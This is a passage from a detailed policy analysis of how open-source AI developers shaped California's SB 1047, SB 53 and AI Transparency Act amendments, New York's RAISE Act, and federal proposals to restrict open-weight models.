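- "Reasonable assurance" was too vague, because the bill explained only that it did not mean certainty.
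- Developers could not responsibly certify that a model or its derivatives would never help to cause a catastrophe.
- The Frontier Model Division would have too much freedom to decide which models the law covered after 2026.
- The definition of open-source AI left out models released with some legal or technical limits.

The complaint about certification was the most serious for anyone publishing weights. The complaint about the division was reasonable for people who fine-tune models, because the committee's text set no minimum cost for the fine-tuning threshold and let the division lower it. The same complaint was much weaker for people who train new models, since only the legislature could lower the $100 million minimum. The request to broaden the definition conflicted with the Open Source Initiative's position that open source must allow any use, although the letter suggested working with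 the Initiative. The request also mattered little, because the definition was relevant only to a committee that would advise on open-source AI.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had made much more detailed requests two weeks earlier. On 23 July, it told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill only with substantial changes (Anthropic, 2024). It wanted the state to hold companies responsible if poor safety plans contributed to a catastrophe, rather than prescribe safety measures in advance.

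The two letters help to explain where the August changes came from.

The changes to the regulator and to fines imposed before harm occurs mostly match Anthropic's requests. Anthropic asked the legislature to abolish the Frontier Model Division and let the Government Operations Agency adjust the thresholds, and the final text did both. The open-source letter had asked for clearer instructions to the division, not for its removal. Bustamante, summarising the bill for a European legal newsletter, attributes the August amendments to "industry advice". However, Wiener had already promised the Assembly committee in June to restructure enforcement, so Anthropic may have influenced the details more than the decision to change enforcement.

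Both letters probably contributed to the change in the standard of care. The open-source groups criticized the words "reasonable assurance", while Anthropic proposed that the quality of a company's safety plan should help decide whether it had exercised "reasonable care". The final text uses Anthropic's phrase and test.

The $10 million fine-tuning threshold very likely came from Anthropic too, which had proposed $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin presents the threshold as a protection for open source. Calvin was a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and was writing to win over critics. Under another August change on Calvin's list, a firm would count only its own fine-tuning towards the threshold. This addressed a problem specific to open models, whose earlier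 fine-tuning is often undocumented.

Open-source developers have their best claim to have shaped the bill in its shutdown duty. The June analysis says that the original duty had caused "constant consternation for the open-source community". MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) reports Wiener's explanation that concerns about open source led him to limit the duty to models in the developer's possession and to end the developer's responsibility for models that others had effectively turned into different ones. But the California Chamber of Commerce had also complained about the shutdown duty. The committee then replaced Wiener's awkward wording about licences with the simpler test of control.

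Wiener drew much the same distinction in August, in a statement quoted in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024). He credited Anthropic and others in industry with the latest amendments, and said earlier changes were made for the "unique needs of the open source community". He had a political reason to show both groups that he had listened, but his account fits the order of the drafts and is more specific than the Commission official's praise for developers after the Cyber Resilience Act.

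Anthropic (2024) told Newsom on 21 August that the bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal, and that its benefits now "likely outweigh" its costs. Mozilla still opposed the bill as it went to the governor, mainly because the new board could oversee changes to the computing threshold without a rule for relaxing it as AI proved safe. This was a narrow ground for a veto, because the final text required yearly updates to keep the law focused on models with a significant risk, and the fixed minimum costs protected small developers.

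### The argument over liability

Meta had more to lose than most open-source developers because it could afford to train a covered model and it published its weights. It hosted events to rally start-ups against the bill, according to *In Dreamforce 'stunt,' Newsom signs AI bills to rein in election misinformation*, an article republished by the National Organization for Women. The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM launched in 2023 with universities and other companies, also opposed the bill, arguing that it would discourage open development. Roll Call quotes Mozilla as saying that the bill would probably have shut out people building on open source, from "big players like Meta" to academics and nonprofits. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) warned Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment.

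Supporters replied that many of these warnings described an earlier version of the bill or provisions it had never contained. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the reach of the "kill switch" and the range of developers covered among the points opponents misrepresented. According to the June committee, the bill's threshold was about ten times the computing power used for any existing model. At that level, the bill would not have covered any open model of the time or an academic fine-tuning a small one.

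In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, welcomed the 25% rule because without it a developer might have been liable for unrelated models that others trained on top of its own. But he thought that people who wanted any modification to end the developer's responsibility were really asking for no rules on open models. He also conceded that exempting public copies from the shutdown requirement defeated its purpose, because those were the copies that nobody could stop.

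The main disagreement was over what a developer owes people harmed by someone else's use of its model. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. Anthropic accepted that a laptop manufacturer should not be liable when a terrorist uses its laptop to plan an attack, but argued that AI is different because developers can train a model to avoid destructive behaviour. It said they therefore have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them.

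Anthropic's argument is weaker for open weights in one respect, because users can remove a model's trained refusals. It still applies to precautions developers can take before release, and the word processor comparison doesn't refute that part. A word processor adds almost nothing to a criminal's ability to demand a ransom, whereas the final bill applied only where a model had caused or "materially enabled" a catastrophe. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

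### A $150 million model and two fine-tuned versions

Suppose a laboratory spends $150 million on computing power to train a model and publishes the weights. One firm fine-tunes the model for $2 million and another for $12 million. Each sells its version, and a customer uses it for a cyberattack that causes $600 million of damage to a power grid.

The answer depends on the price of computing power, because the final bill set thresholds in both operations and dollars. Mowshowitz cites a rough estimate that 10^26 operations cost $70 million in early 2024. At that price, the laboratory used about 2.1 × 10^26 operations, the first firm about 2.9 × 10^24 and the second about 1.7 × 10^25. The original is therefore a covered model under every version of the bill.

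| Version | Fine-tuning needed to make a new model | Who has the bill's duties for the $2 million version? | For the $12 million version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | No amount is enough | The laboratory | The laboratory |
| Wiener's amendments, 5 June | More than 25% of the original, about $37.5 million | The laboratory | The laboratory |
| Committee text, later in June | 3 × 10^25 operations, about $21 million | The laboratory | The laboratory |
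| August | 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | The laboratory | The laboratory |

The second firm spends more than $10 million but uses too few operations to become a developer under the bill. It would become one only if the price of 10^26 operations fell to $40 million or less. Anthropic's proposal would have had the same result in 2024, because 10% of the laboratory's cost is $15 million.

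At 2024 prices, the amendments therefore left the same party responsible for each version but changed the laboratory's obligations. Under the February text, the laboratory had to prevent catastrophic use of derivatives through reasonable safeguards, and the state could fine it for a violation even if no harm had occurred. Under the August text, a court would ask whether the laboratory had taken reasonable care, including by testing what could happen after fine-tuning, and whether its model had materially enabled the attack. If the laboratory had broken the law and the violation had caused the damage, the first fine could be up to 10% of its computing cost, or $15 million, and it might also have to pay damages.

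The bill left other laws in place, so the attacker would still have faced prosecution and victims could still have sued either firm for negligence. If computing became cheap enough for the second firm to count as a developer, that firm would have had to test its own model, write a safety plan and pay for audits. Even then, the laboratory would have kept some responsibility, because its own safety plan had to consider how others might use its model to create another covered model.

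The $2 million case also exposes a drafting mistake. The August text counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so, read literally, the first firm's version is neither a covered model nor a derivative unless somebody combines it with other software. The legislature is very unlikely to have meant to leave a gap for cheap modifications, and Calvin describes the $10 million figure only as a way to spare small fine-tuners from duties. The laboratory could have used the gap in its defence, but a court could still have found that the original model, which the bill clearly covered, had materially enabled the attack.

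Raising the fine-tuning threshold helped small firms that modify models, but it left the developers who publish the original models responsible for more of the modified versions. Those developers benefited more from two other changes, the standard of reasonable care and the requirement that their model had materially contributed to the harm.

### The veto

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly approved the amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate then passed it again by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

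In the veto message, Governor Newsom objected that the bill chose models by cost and computing power instead of actual risk. The law firm Covington & Burling quotes his argument that smaller, specialised models could be "equally or even more dangerous" and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. Newsom also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe.

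None of these reasons concerned open source, and one was awkward for open-source advocates, because regulating small models according to their risks would cover far more open-source developers than a $100 million threshold would.

Twelve days earlier, however, Newsom had expressed concern about a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", as Covington & Burling also report. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) reports that at the same appearance he also worried about California losing its lead in AI, saying "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." By then, an *Open Letter* had urged him to veto the bill because it would "stifle open-source AI development".

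Newsom's remark is good evidence that he had heard the open-source argument and thought it worth repeating, but it does not establish that the argument led him to veto the bill. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry, and *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) names OpenAI, whose main business was selling access to closed models, among the opponents. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, who campaigned against the bill, celebrated the veto in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, but his reaction is weak evidence of Newsom's motives.

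Open-source opposition probably contributed to the veto, mainly by giving Newsom an objection that did not seem motivated by a large company's profits. Even without that opposition, the worry about California's economy, which many more lobbyists shared, would probably have been a serious obstacle to the bill.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts to propose a new approach. Their June 2025 report became the basis for Wiener's next bill, SB 53. Anthropic supported the bill from early September, citing lessons from SB 1047 (Anthropic, 2025), and Newsom signed it later that month. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, without setting a standard for how well they must do it.

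New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53, and the amendments removed the ban. The amended act takes effect in January 2027. Federal efforts to override state AI laws could still displace both the RAISE Act and SB 53.

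| Subject | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main group covered | Developers above 10^26 operations and $100 million per model | Developers above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | As in SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Required, with a duty of reasonable care | Developer publishes and follows its own | As in SB 53 |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
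| Ability to shut down controlled models | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of computing cost, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

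Several protections survived in SB 53. Developers may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and employees who work on safety can report serious dangers without retaliation. Large developers must publish a plan explaining how they test for dangerous abilities, how they decide whether to release a model, and how they protect its unreleased weights. Because they must also follow that plan, a company that skipped testing fine-tuned versions before release could break the law if it had promised those tests, but would be in a safer legal position if it had not.

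Neither act exempts open-weight developers. SB 53 defines "deploy" to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights requires the same reports as selling access. The plan for protecting weights covers only unreleased weights, as in the EU's Code of Practice. Most nonprofit developers fall well below the computing threshold. A start-up that trains and publishes a very powerful model must produce a basic report about it and report serious incidents, but it need not publish a safety plan until its revenue passes $500 million. A model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue, though the threshold is a sensible measure of who can afford the paperwork.

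Firms that modify models face even less legal risk under SB 53, which counts a person as a frontier developer only if that person used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. In the example above, neither the $2 million firm nor the $12 million firm would qualify. The laboratory would have to publish honest reports and report a catastrophe once it learned that its model had contributed, but SB 53 does not make it liable for the damage. Victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence law, without SB 1047's explanation of what reasonable care requires.

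The published record contains little direct evidence that open-source groups brought about SB 53's lighter duties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from September, lists many late cuts made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped independent audits, reduced the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The opponents it names are business associations, including the Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce. Open-source groups had helped make SB 1047 controversial, which may have influenced SB 53 indirectly by making legislators more cautious.

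### Unworkable duties and lost protections

Two parts of the original SB 1047 were unworkable for open models, because no developer can switch off copies that other people control or foresee everything that others might build from its weights with unlimited further training. Wiener and the Assembly committee had dealt with the first problem by June 2024, and later drafts greatly reduced the second. Dropping these duties removed very little public protection, because nobody could have performed them.

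The final bill's remaining duties required a developer to test a model before release, consider what fine-tuning could do to it, and keep it private if the risk was unreasonable. An open-weight developer can do all of this while it still has the only copy. The duties could have been expensive, and for a sufficiently dangerous model the only lawful choice might have been not to publish the weights. Mozilla and its allies were therefore right that the bill could prevent some open releases, but the bill was meant to prevent releases that carried an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

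The veto and the move to disclosure removed that protection. California can now punish a large developer for lying about its safety plan or ignoring it, but SB 53 gives the state no power to block a release on the grounds that the model is too dangerous. This matters most for open weights, which a developer cannot recall once they are released.

The main loss for hosted models was the shutdown duty, since the objection about other people's copies never applied to them. In July 2025 the Assembly committee proposed requiring developers to at least disclose whether they could shut down the models they controlled. The committee's September summary of SB 53 no longer lists that requirement.

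## Licence termination and the duties of model hubs under California's AI Transparency Act

The AI Transparency Act, which California's legislature passed in 2024 as SB 942, requires developers of image, video and audio generators to mark what their systems make. If developers learned that a licensee had altered a system so that it could no longer add the marks, they had to revoke the licence. The Act assumed that they could do so, much as the first draft of SB 1047 assumed that developers could switch off other people's copies of a model. In June 2026 GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs objected that open-source licences are irrevocable. SB 1000, which Newsom signed on 30 September, lets developers warn the licensee instead. It also extends the Act to small developers, which greatly widens a rule that model hubs must follow from 1 January 2027.

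### What the marks do and how people remove them

State senator Josh Becker, who wrote both bills, compared the marks to a "nutrition list" of what went into a piece of content, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content*. The Act calls such a mark a latent disclosure, meaning machine-readable data that people do not normally notice in the file. It must give the developer's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. Developers must also offer a free tool that reads the marks, or direct users to someone else's.

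The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) describes a three-step plan to mark AI-made content, mark much genuine content as genuine, and display both kinds of mark online. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) covers the last two steps, imposing duties on large online platforms from 2027 and on makers of cameras and phones from 2028. The committee's examples of harm include fake nude images of 16 eighth-grade students at a California middle school and a video call with fake colleagues that cost a multinational company's Hong Kong office $25.6 million.

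Developers can attach a signed record to a file or hide a pattern, called a watermark, in its pixels or sound, but people can defeat both. WITNESS (2026), a civil-society group that helps people record and verify video evidence, told Becker that the leading kind of signed record, Content Credentials, matches the exact bytes of a file, so cropping a picture breaks the link. The Assembly committee notes that screenshots, compression and ordinary editing programs can remove watermarks. People can also run a genuine photograph through a generator so that it comes out marked as AI-made.

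People who run an open-weight generator themselves can often delete the step that adds the mark, so the image never carries one. A developer can make this harder by training the model to mark every picture without a separate step, but someone with the weights can retrain the model until the mark fades.

The Act requires marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", which no developer can guarantee for a model that others can modify. On a strict reading, publishing the weights of any image generator could be unlawful. The June 2026 draft of SB 1000 made this reading less likely by applying the whole duty only "to the extent it is technically feasible". A developer who builds in the most durable marks available before publishing the weights has probably complied.

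SB 1000 also removed the requirement to offer users a visible label, so the Act now depends entirely on marks that only software can read. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) explains that visible labels seemed easy to fake. ForensicVB, a company that supported the bill, cited reports that offenders label real images of child sexual abuse as AI-generated so that investigators will look elsewhere first. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy objected that a visible label is still the quickest way for consumers to learn where content came from.

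### The licensing clause in four versions

A licensee is anyone who has permission to use a system, which for an open model means everyone who downloads it. The drafts of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026) show three changes to the developer's duties towards licensees.

| Point | SB 942, 2024 | SB 1000, February and March 2026 | SB 1000, 9 June | Law of 30 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 1 million monthly users | Any size | Any size | Any size |
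| What the licence or contract must include | A duty to keep the system able to add marks | A duty to include marks that meet the Act's criteria, if feasible | A duty to comply with the Act, and the developer's right to end permission | Nothing; the developer tells licensees about their duties |
| Whose violations count | Any licensee the developer knows about | Any licensee the developer knows about | Identifiable licensees the developer knows about | Identifiable licensees the developer knows about |
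| What the developer must do | Revoke within 96 hours | Revoke within 48 hours | Terminate within 72 hours | Terminate or notify within 72 hours |
| What the licensee must do | Stop using the system after revocation | Stop using it after revocation | Stop using or sharing it, including copies and modified versions | After a notice, fix it or stop, and report within 96 hours |
| Duty to monitor licensees | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None | None |

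The June changes removed much of the practical burden on open-weight developers, who rarely know who has downloaded a model or what they did with it. The Assembly committee says the new licensing language was meant to fit "common licensing practices". But the June draft still required particular licence terms for every release, even if nobody removed a mark. A developer could not release an image generator under an unaltered standard open-source licence, because no standard licence contains those terms.

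The final law dropped the required terms. A developer only has to notify licensees of their obligations when it grants the licence, which an open-weight developer could presumably do in a file that accompanies the weights. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the next steps as a process of notice, remediation and reporting. If the licensee does not report back, or reports that it has neither fixed the system nor stopped using it, the developer must tell California's Attorney General, but the law sets no deadline for doing so.

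The drafters left a gap for developers who choose termination. The duties to fix the system, stop using it and report back now apply only to a licensee "that receives a notice". A developer can meet its own duty by terminating permission without sending one, and the Attorney General may never hear about the violation. Termination works if the developer runs the system on its own servers, because it can cut off access. If the licensee has a copy, the developer would have to sue to enforce the termination.

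### Whether open licences allow termination

*Advocating for fixes to California AI Transparency Act to protect open source* (Tucker, 2026) announced the four companies' letter on GitHub's blog on 23 June. According to GitHub's summary, open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable so that people can safely build on one another's work, and a duty to revoke them would create uncertainty throughout the software supply chain. The companies also argued that the duty was unnecessary because the Act already applied directly to anyone who modifies and deploys a system. They asked California to follow the EU's marking code and accept a notice in the documentation as enough.

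The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that enforces free-software licences, disagreed. In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, Kühn (2026) replied on 3 July that free licences could accommodate the clause and that the systems the companies wanted to protect were not free software anyway. In *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000* (2026), a letter for supporters to adapt and send to Becker, the Conservancy found "no fatal flaws" in the bill's treatment of open source.

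Both sides' arguments can be tested against three common licences. Suppose a developer publishes an image generator, and a licensee deletes the code that marks the images.

| Licence | Does deleting the marks break it? | Could the developer add a term against this? |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | No; it allows any modification and has no termination clause | Yes, for new releases |
| Apache 2.0 | No; it calls its copyright permission "irrevocable" | Yes, for new releases |
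| GPL, version 3 | No; permission ends only if someone breaks the GPL's own terms | Doubtful; it allows only certain added restrictions |

Kühn accepts that the MIT licence is irrevocable but points out that it lets people redistribute software with extra terms. A company could therefore publish a model under the MIT licence plus a condition that nobody may remove the marks, which would have satisfied the June draft. But this condition would restrict how people may modify the model, so the model would probably no longer meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. The company also could not add the condition to copies that people already had. Kühn shows that a developer could comply with the clause, but not that it could do so with an unmodified open-source licence, as the companies wanted.

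The GPL is closer to the Conservancy's description because it ends automatically for anyone who breaks its terms. Kühn notes that the June draft replaced "revoke" with "terminate", the word the GPL uses. However, the GPL has no term about marking pictures, so a licensee does not break it by removing the marks.

Kühn's answer is section 12 of the GPL, under which someone who cannot satisfy both the licence and a conflicting outside obligation must stop distributing the software. On Kühn's reading, everyone from the original company down to its licensees would have to stop. That avoids a legal contradiction but takes the software out of circulation, the disruption the companies had warned about. Section 12 also doesn't cover private use, which the June draft required a terminated licensee to give up. As a fallback, Kühn suggests adding to the GPL's section on extra terms, which currently lists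 the restrictions a developer may add and lets recipients remove any others.

The GPL also has a notice-and-cure rule, which makes the final law seem less foreign to free software. The GPL permanently restores the licence of a first-time violator who fixes the problem within 30 days of a notice, while California allows 96 hours.

The argument that the clause affects no free software depends on which systems the Act covers. Kühn challenged GitHub to name one open-source system that the clause would affect, and wrote that no widely used generator came close to being free software. The challenge was fair while the Act covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. WITNESS repeated the point in August, writing that none of the systems "this bill would actually reach" were open source. By then the bill covered every image generator available to Californians, including a research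 model published with its code and data.

A model can have an irrevocable licence without being fully open source. In 2024 Black Forest Labs published the weights of an image generator, FLUX.1 schnell, under Apache 2.0. The release lacks the training code and the description of the data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, so Kühn is right that the model is not open source. But the company still cannot revoke a user's Apache licence for deleting a watermark, so the licence conflicts with the Act.

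The companies overstated how often they would have had to revoke licences, since the June draft required them to act only against identifiable licensees they knew about. But their objection to the compulsory licence terms was sound, and the Conservancy did not fully rebut it.

### Who brought about the changes

The letter cannot have caused the longer deadline, the limit to identifiable licensees or the rule against compulsory monitoring. These important changes were among the amendments of 9 June, and GitHub announced the letter two weeks later, criticising the bill as it then stood. The companies may have spoken to Becker's staff earlier, but the Assembly committee credits only unnamed stakeholders.

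The companies' request is a much more likely explanation for the amendments of 21 August, which made termination optional and removed the compulsory licence terms. The companies made the request two months earlier, and the amendments gave them most of what they wanted. The Assembly's floor analysis explains the new "notice-and-cure" provision as a way of "accounting for common digital licensing practices", which was the subject of the companies' complaint, but it does not name the companies.

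Other groups had lobbied on the termination clause. In June, TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, complained that the bill left developers to police their customers, and asked for it to place duties directly on licensees. The August text did so. WITNESS, by contrast, asked legislators on 17 August to keep the clause as drafted, but they made termination optional four days later.

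The four companies therefore probably helped to end mandatory termination, while TechNet's request better explains the new duties on licensees. Legislators did not go as far as the companies wanted. A notice in the documentation is enough at release, but a developer who learns of a violation by an identifiable licensee must still act.

WITNESS had argued that termination was the only way to stop a licensee who removes the marks. This argument would have been strong under SB 942, which did not cover small developers. Under SB 1000, a licensee who publishes a modified generator has its own duty to mark content, and the state can enforce that duty without the original developer's help. WITNESS's argument still applies to a licensee who uses an altered system privately, such as a studio that makes unmarked political videos for clients. The studio does not offer a system to the public, so the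 Act applies to it mainly through the licensing clause.

### What hubs must do from January 2027

AB 853 added a single sentence about hubs, under which a hosting platform may not "knowingly make available" a generative AI system that does not place the required disclosures, starting on 1 January 2027. A hosting platform is any website or application that offers the source code or weights of such a system for download, whether free or paid. The definition has no minimum size, so it covers a university's download page as well as Hugging Face and GitHub.

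The definition is also missing a word after "model weights", and its phrase "by a resident of the state" could refer to either the person who downloads the system or the person who made it. The first reading is more natural because the rest of the Act applies to systems that people in California can use. SB 1000 repeats the definition without correcting it.

The Act does not define "knowingly" either. In ordinary usage, a hub knows that a system lacks marks if someone responsible at the hub is aware of the facts about that particular system. A complaint with a link to the model and a reproducible test would probably be enough, but a general suspicion that some uploads lack marks probably would not. The case is harder if a model's description advertises "watermark removed" and no employee has read the page. The hub has the information on its servers, but a court might not treat that as knowledge.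 Courts sometimes treat deliberately avoiding information as knowledge, so a hub that ignored its complaints inbox would be taking a risk.

The rule gives hubs a reason not to test uploads. A hub that scans every image generator will discover models that it must then remove, but that it could lawfully have kept hosting if it had waited for complaints. SB 1000's statement that nobody has to monitor protects developers but not hubs, which have to rely on the word "knowingly" in the rule.

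Deleting the million-user threshold made this rule much broader. Under SB 942, only developers of very popular systems had to mark their output, so hubs could reasonably read AB 853 as applying only to those systems. Since September 2026, developers have had to mark the output of almost every publicly available image, video or audio generator, including small derivative models. The duty still doesn't cover text generators.

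Becker justified the deletion by saying that marking costs little compared with developing a model. That is true for a company that trains its own generator but less convincing for someone who fine-tunes an existing one over a weekend, although keeping the original developer's marking code may cost nothing. The Senate committee gave the more specific reason that the duty should also fall on people who "download and modify open-source systems".

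The four companies' letter argued that the Act already covered people who modify systems, which was generally true only because SB 1000 removed the threshold. Removing it also increased the number of models that GitHub and Hugging Face may have to take down. GitHub's summary of the letter does not mention the hub rule.

### Fines and who can enforce them

Violating the Act carries a penalty of $5,000 per violation. Only the Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for the money, and a winning plaintiff also recovers legal costs. For developers, large online platforms and makers of cameras or phones, each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that omits required marks for 30 days could owe $150,000.

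The act does not list model hubs among the parties fined for each day of a violation. A hub that knowingly offers one unmarked model for 30 days might therefore owe $5,000 in total, though a court could decide that each download or each model is a separate violation. The largest hubs could face daily fines if a court classed them as large online platforms, a group that includes file-sharing services with more than two million monthly users.

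SB 1000 also deleted a clause that let public lawyers seek a court order against a licensee who kept using a system after losing permission. The clause had become defective during drafting, because the bill moved the licensee's duties to another subdivision but left the old cross-reference in place. A licensee who ignores a notice still violates the Act and can owe $5,000. But the Act no longer expressly provides for an order to stop, and the state might have to seek one under its general law on unfair competition.

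A lawsuit filed before 30 September cannot continue if the conduct is lawful under the amended Act, so a developer that failed to revoke a licence in August may not be liable. The Act also exempts systems that mainly serve as assistive technology, such as voice tools for people who cannot speak, until 2029. A developer that falsely claims this exemption owes $50,000 for each day of the violation.

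It is hard to predict how much enforcement will follow. In *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the Senate Committee on Appropriations warned in April that covering more developers could bring more cases to court, but California's Department of Justice expected no significant cost. The department made that estimate before legislators required the Attorney General to set up a system for receiving reports about licensees.

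### A hobbyist's image model

Suppose a company publishes an image generator under Apache 2.0, with code that marks every picture and a file that explains licensees' duties. A hobbyist in Fresno fine-tunes it, deletes the marking code because it slows the program, and uploads the modified model to a hub. A week later, a researcher tests that model and sends the results to the company and the hub.

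| Time | Company | Hobbyist | Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 4 January 2027 | Unaware | Uploads the model without marks | Unaware |
| Monday 11 January, 9 a.m. | Learns of the change; 72 hours begin | Unaware of the complaint | Learns that the model lacks marks; may no longer offer it |
| Thursday 14 January, 9 a.m. | Deadline to terminate or notify; sends a notice | Receives the notice; 96 hours begin | No further deadline |
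| Monday 18 January, 9 a.m. | Must tell the Attorney General if the hobbyist has not complied or reported | Deadline to restore the marks or stop, and to report | No further deadline |

The company's 72 hours and the hobbyist's 96 add up to exactly a week. The company cannot terminate an Apache licence, so it has to choose the notice. The law gives the hub no time to investigate once it knows the marks are missing, so a cautious hub would take the model down on Monday and restore it if the hobbyist adds them back.

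By publishing a generator that Californians can use, the hobbyist also became a covered developer, with a separate duty to mark its output since 4 January. The Act does not expressly say that fixing the problem after a notice cancels earlier violations. By 18 January the model would have been unmarked for 14 full days, which could cost the hobbyist up to $70,000. The Act allows a public lawyer to demand that sum, though one would be unlikely to do so if the hobbyist had acted innocently and fixed the model at once.

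The outcome changes if the researcher writes only to the company, because the Act doesn't require the company to tell the hub. The model could stay online throughout the 168 hours, and even after the company has reported the hobbyist, until somebody sends the hub enough information to give it knowledge. Requiring developers to send the hub copies of their notices would close this gap with little extra work.

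If the hobbyist uses a pseudonym and gives no contact details, the company may have no identifiable licensee to notify. If the hobbyist lives abroad, California will find it hard to collect a fine. The hub can remove the model in both cases, so the hub rule offers more protection than any version of the licensing clause did. The rule still cannot affect copies downloaded before 11 January, or someone who removes the marks at home.

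For this model, the public loses almost nothing from the end of mandatory termination, because the company could not have terminated the licence anyway. The loss is greater for hosted systems. If an advertising agency uses a generator on a company's servers and has the marks removed, the company can close the agency's account within minutes. The June draft would have required the company to end the agency's permission within 72 hours. Under the final law, the company may send a notice on the last day and let the agency continue for another 96 hours. Legislators could have limited the notice option to licences that the developer cannot revoke.

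### The exemption in the age-assurance bill

Buffy Wicks, the Assembly member who wrote AB 853, took a different approach to open source in AB 1856, which would exempt distributors of freely licensed operating systems and applications from her earlier Digital Age Assurance Act. That Act, the law on age signals that worried Linux developers, starts to apply in 2027 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Age verification signals*, 2026). CyberInsider (2026) reports that the Senate passed AB 1856 by 39 votes to 0 on 26 August 2026 and the Assembly agreed by 69 to 0 the next day, but the bill still needed Newsom's signature.

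AB 1856 would exempt these distributors from the duties of an operating-system provider because of their licence. SB 1000 has no such exemption, and the duty to add marks applies whether or not a licence is open. SB 1000 does give narrower relief, which depends on whether a developer knows about a violation and can identify the licensee.

Public pressure had a clearer effect on the age bill. EFF, an American digital-rights group, wrote that legislators moved towards exempting open-source developers "after public outrage". It also warned that the version before the Assembly that spring would have extended age checks to web browsers and websites, so the exemption did not make the bill less intrusive for everyone else.

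There are good reasons to treat the two laws differently. A volunteer-run operating system may have no user accounts where it could ask for an age, and the law would still cover the few large companies whose devices most children use. Developers of image generators can add marks before they release the weights, even if they cannot stop others from removing the marks. Open models also contribute to the problem the AI Transparency Act addresses. The Assembly committee reports that people have used them to build cheap, simple services that turn photographs of clothed women and children into fake nudes.

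A licence is also a poor guide to what a distributor can do. A company with a large staff that sells laptops with user accounts and its own version of Linux could easily send an age signal, but AB 1856 would exempt it because the system is freely licensed. If SB 1000 had used the same test, a company could have released an image generator to millions of users under Apache 2.0 that didn't mark its images.

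## Proposals to restrict open weights in United States federal policy

The federal debate has been about whether the government should stop some open releases altogether or stop Americans from using them, whereas California's laws set duties for people who release or host models. The Biden and Trump administrations both considered restrictions, but neither banned anyone from publishing a model's weights. The debate resumed in July 2026, when a Chinese company released an open-weight model that nearly matched the best American ones at a much lower price.

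### Four measures that people call a ban

| Measure | Whom the government could reach | Whom or what it could not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid publication of weights | American developers and model hubs | Developers and websites abroad; copies already downloaded |
| Control the export of weights | Companies that hold unpublished weights | Weights that anyone can download; foreign models entering the country |
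| Forbid use of foreign models | Federal agencies, contractors, cloud companies and other established businesses | Private users, criminals, and products whose makers hide which model they use |
| Attach conditions to release | American developers before they publish; foreign ones that want American customers | Foreign developers with no American business |

A ban on publication would invite a constitutional challenge. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that export controls on encryption source code unlawfully restrained speech. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the controls before any new ruling. Judges could treat weights differently, because programmers read source code to learn how a program works and nobody reads weights that way. Even if the courts upheld a ban, the US government could not stop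 a Chinese company from publishing weights on a Chinese server. The Chinese government does have that power, and *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that it was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open weights.

Export controls are better suited to weights that a company keeps private, because a developer cannot switch off a model once its weights are published. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's hosted models. Anthropic could not practically sort the users of a shared cloud service by nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide, as The Next Web reports.

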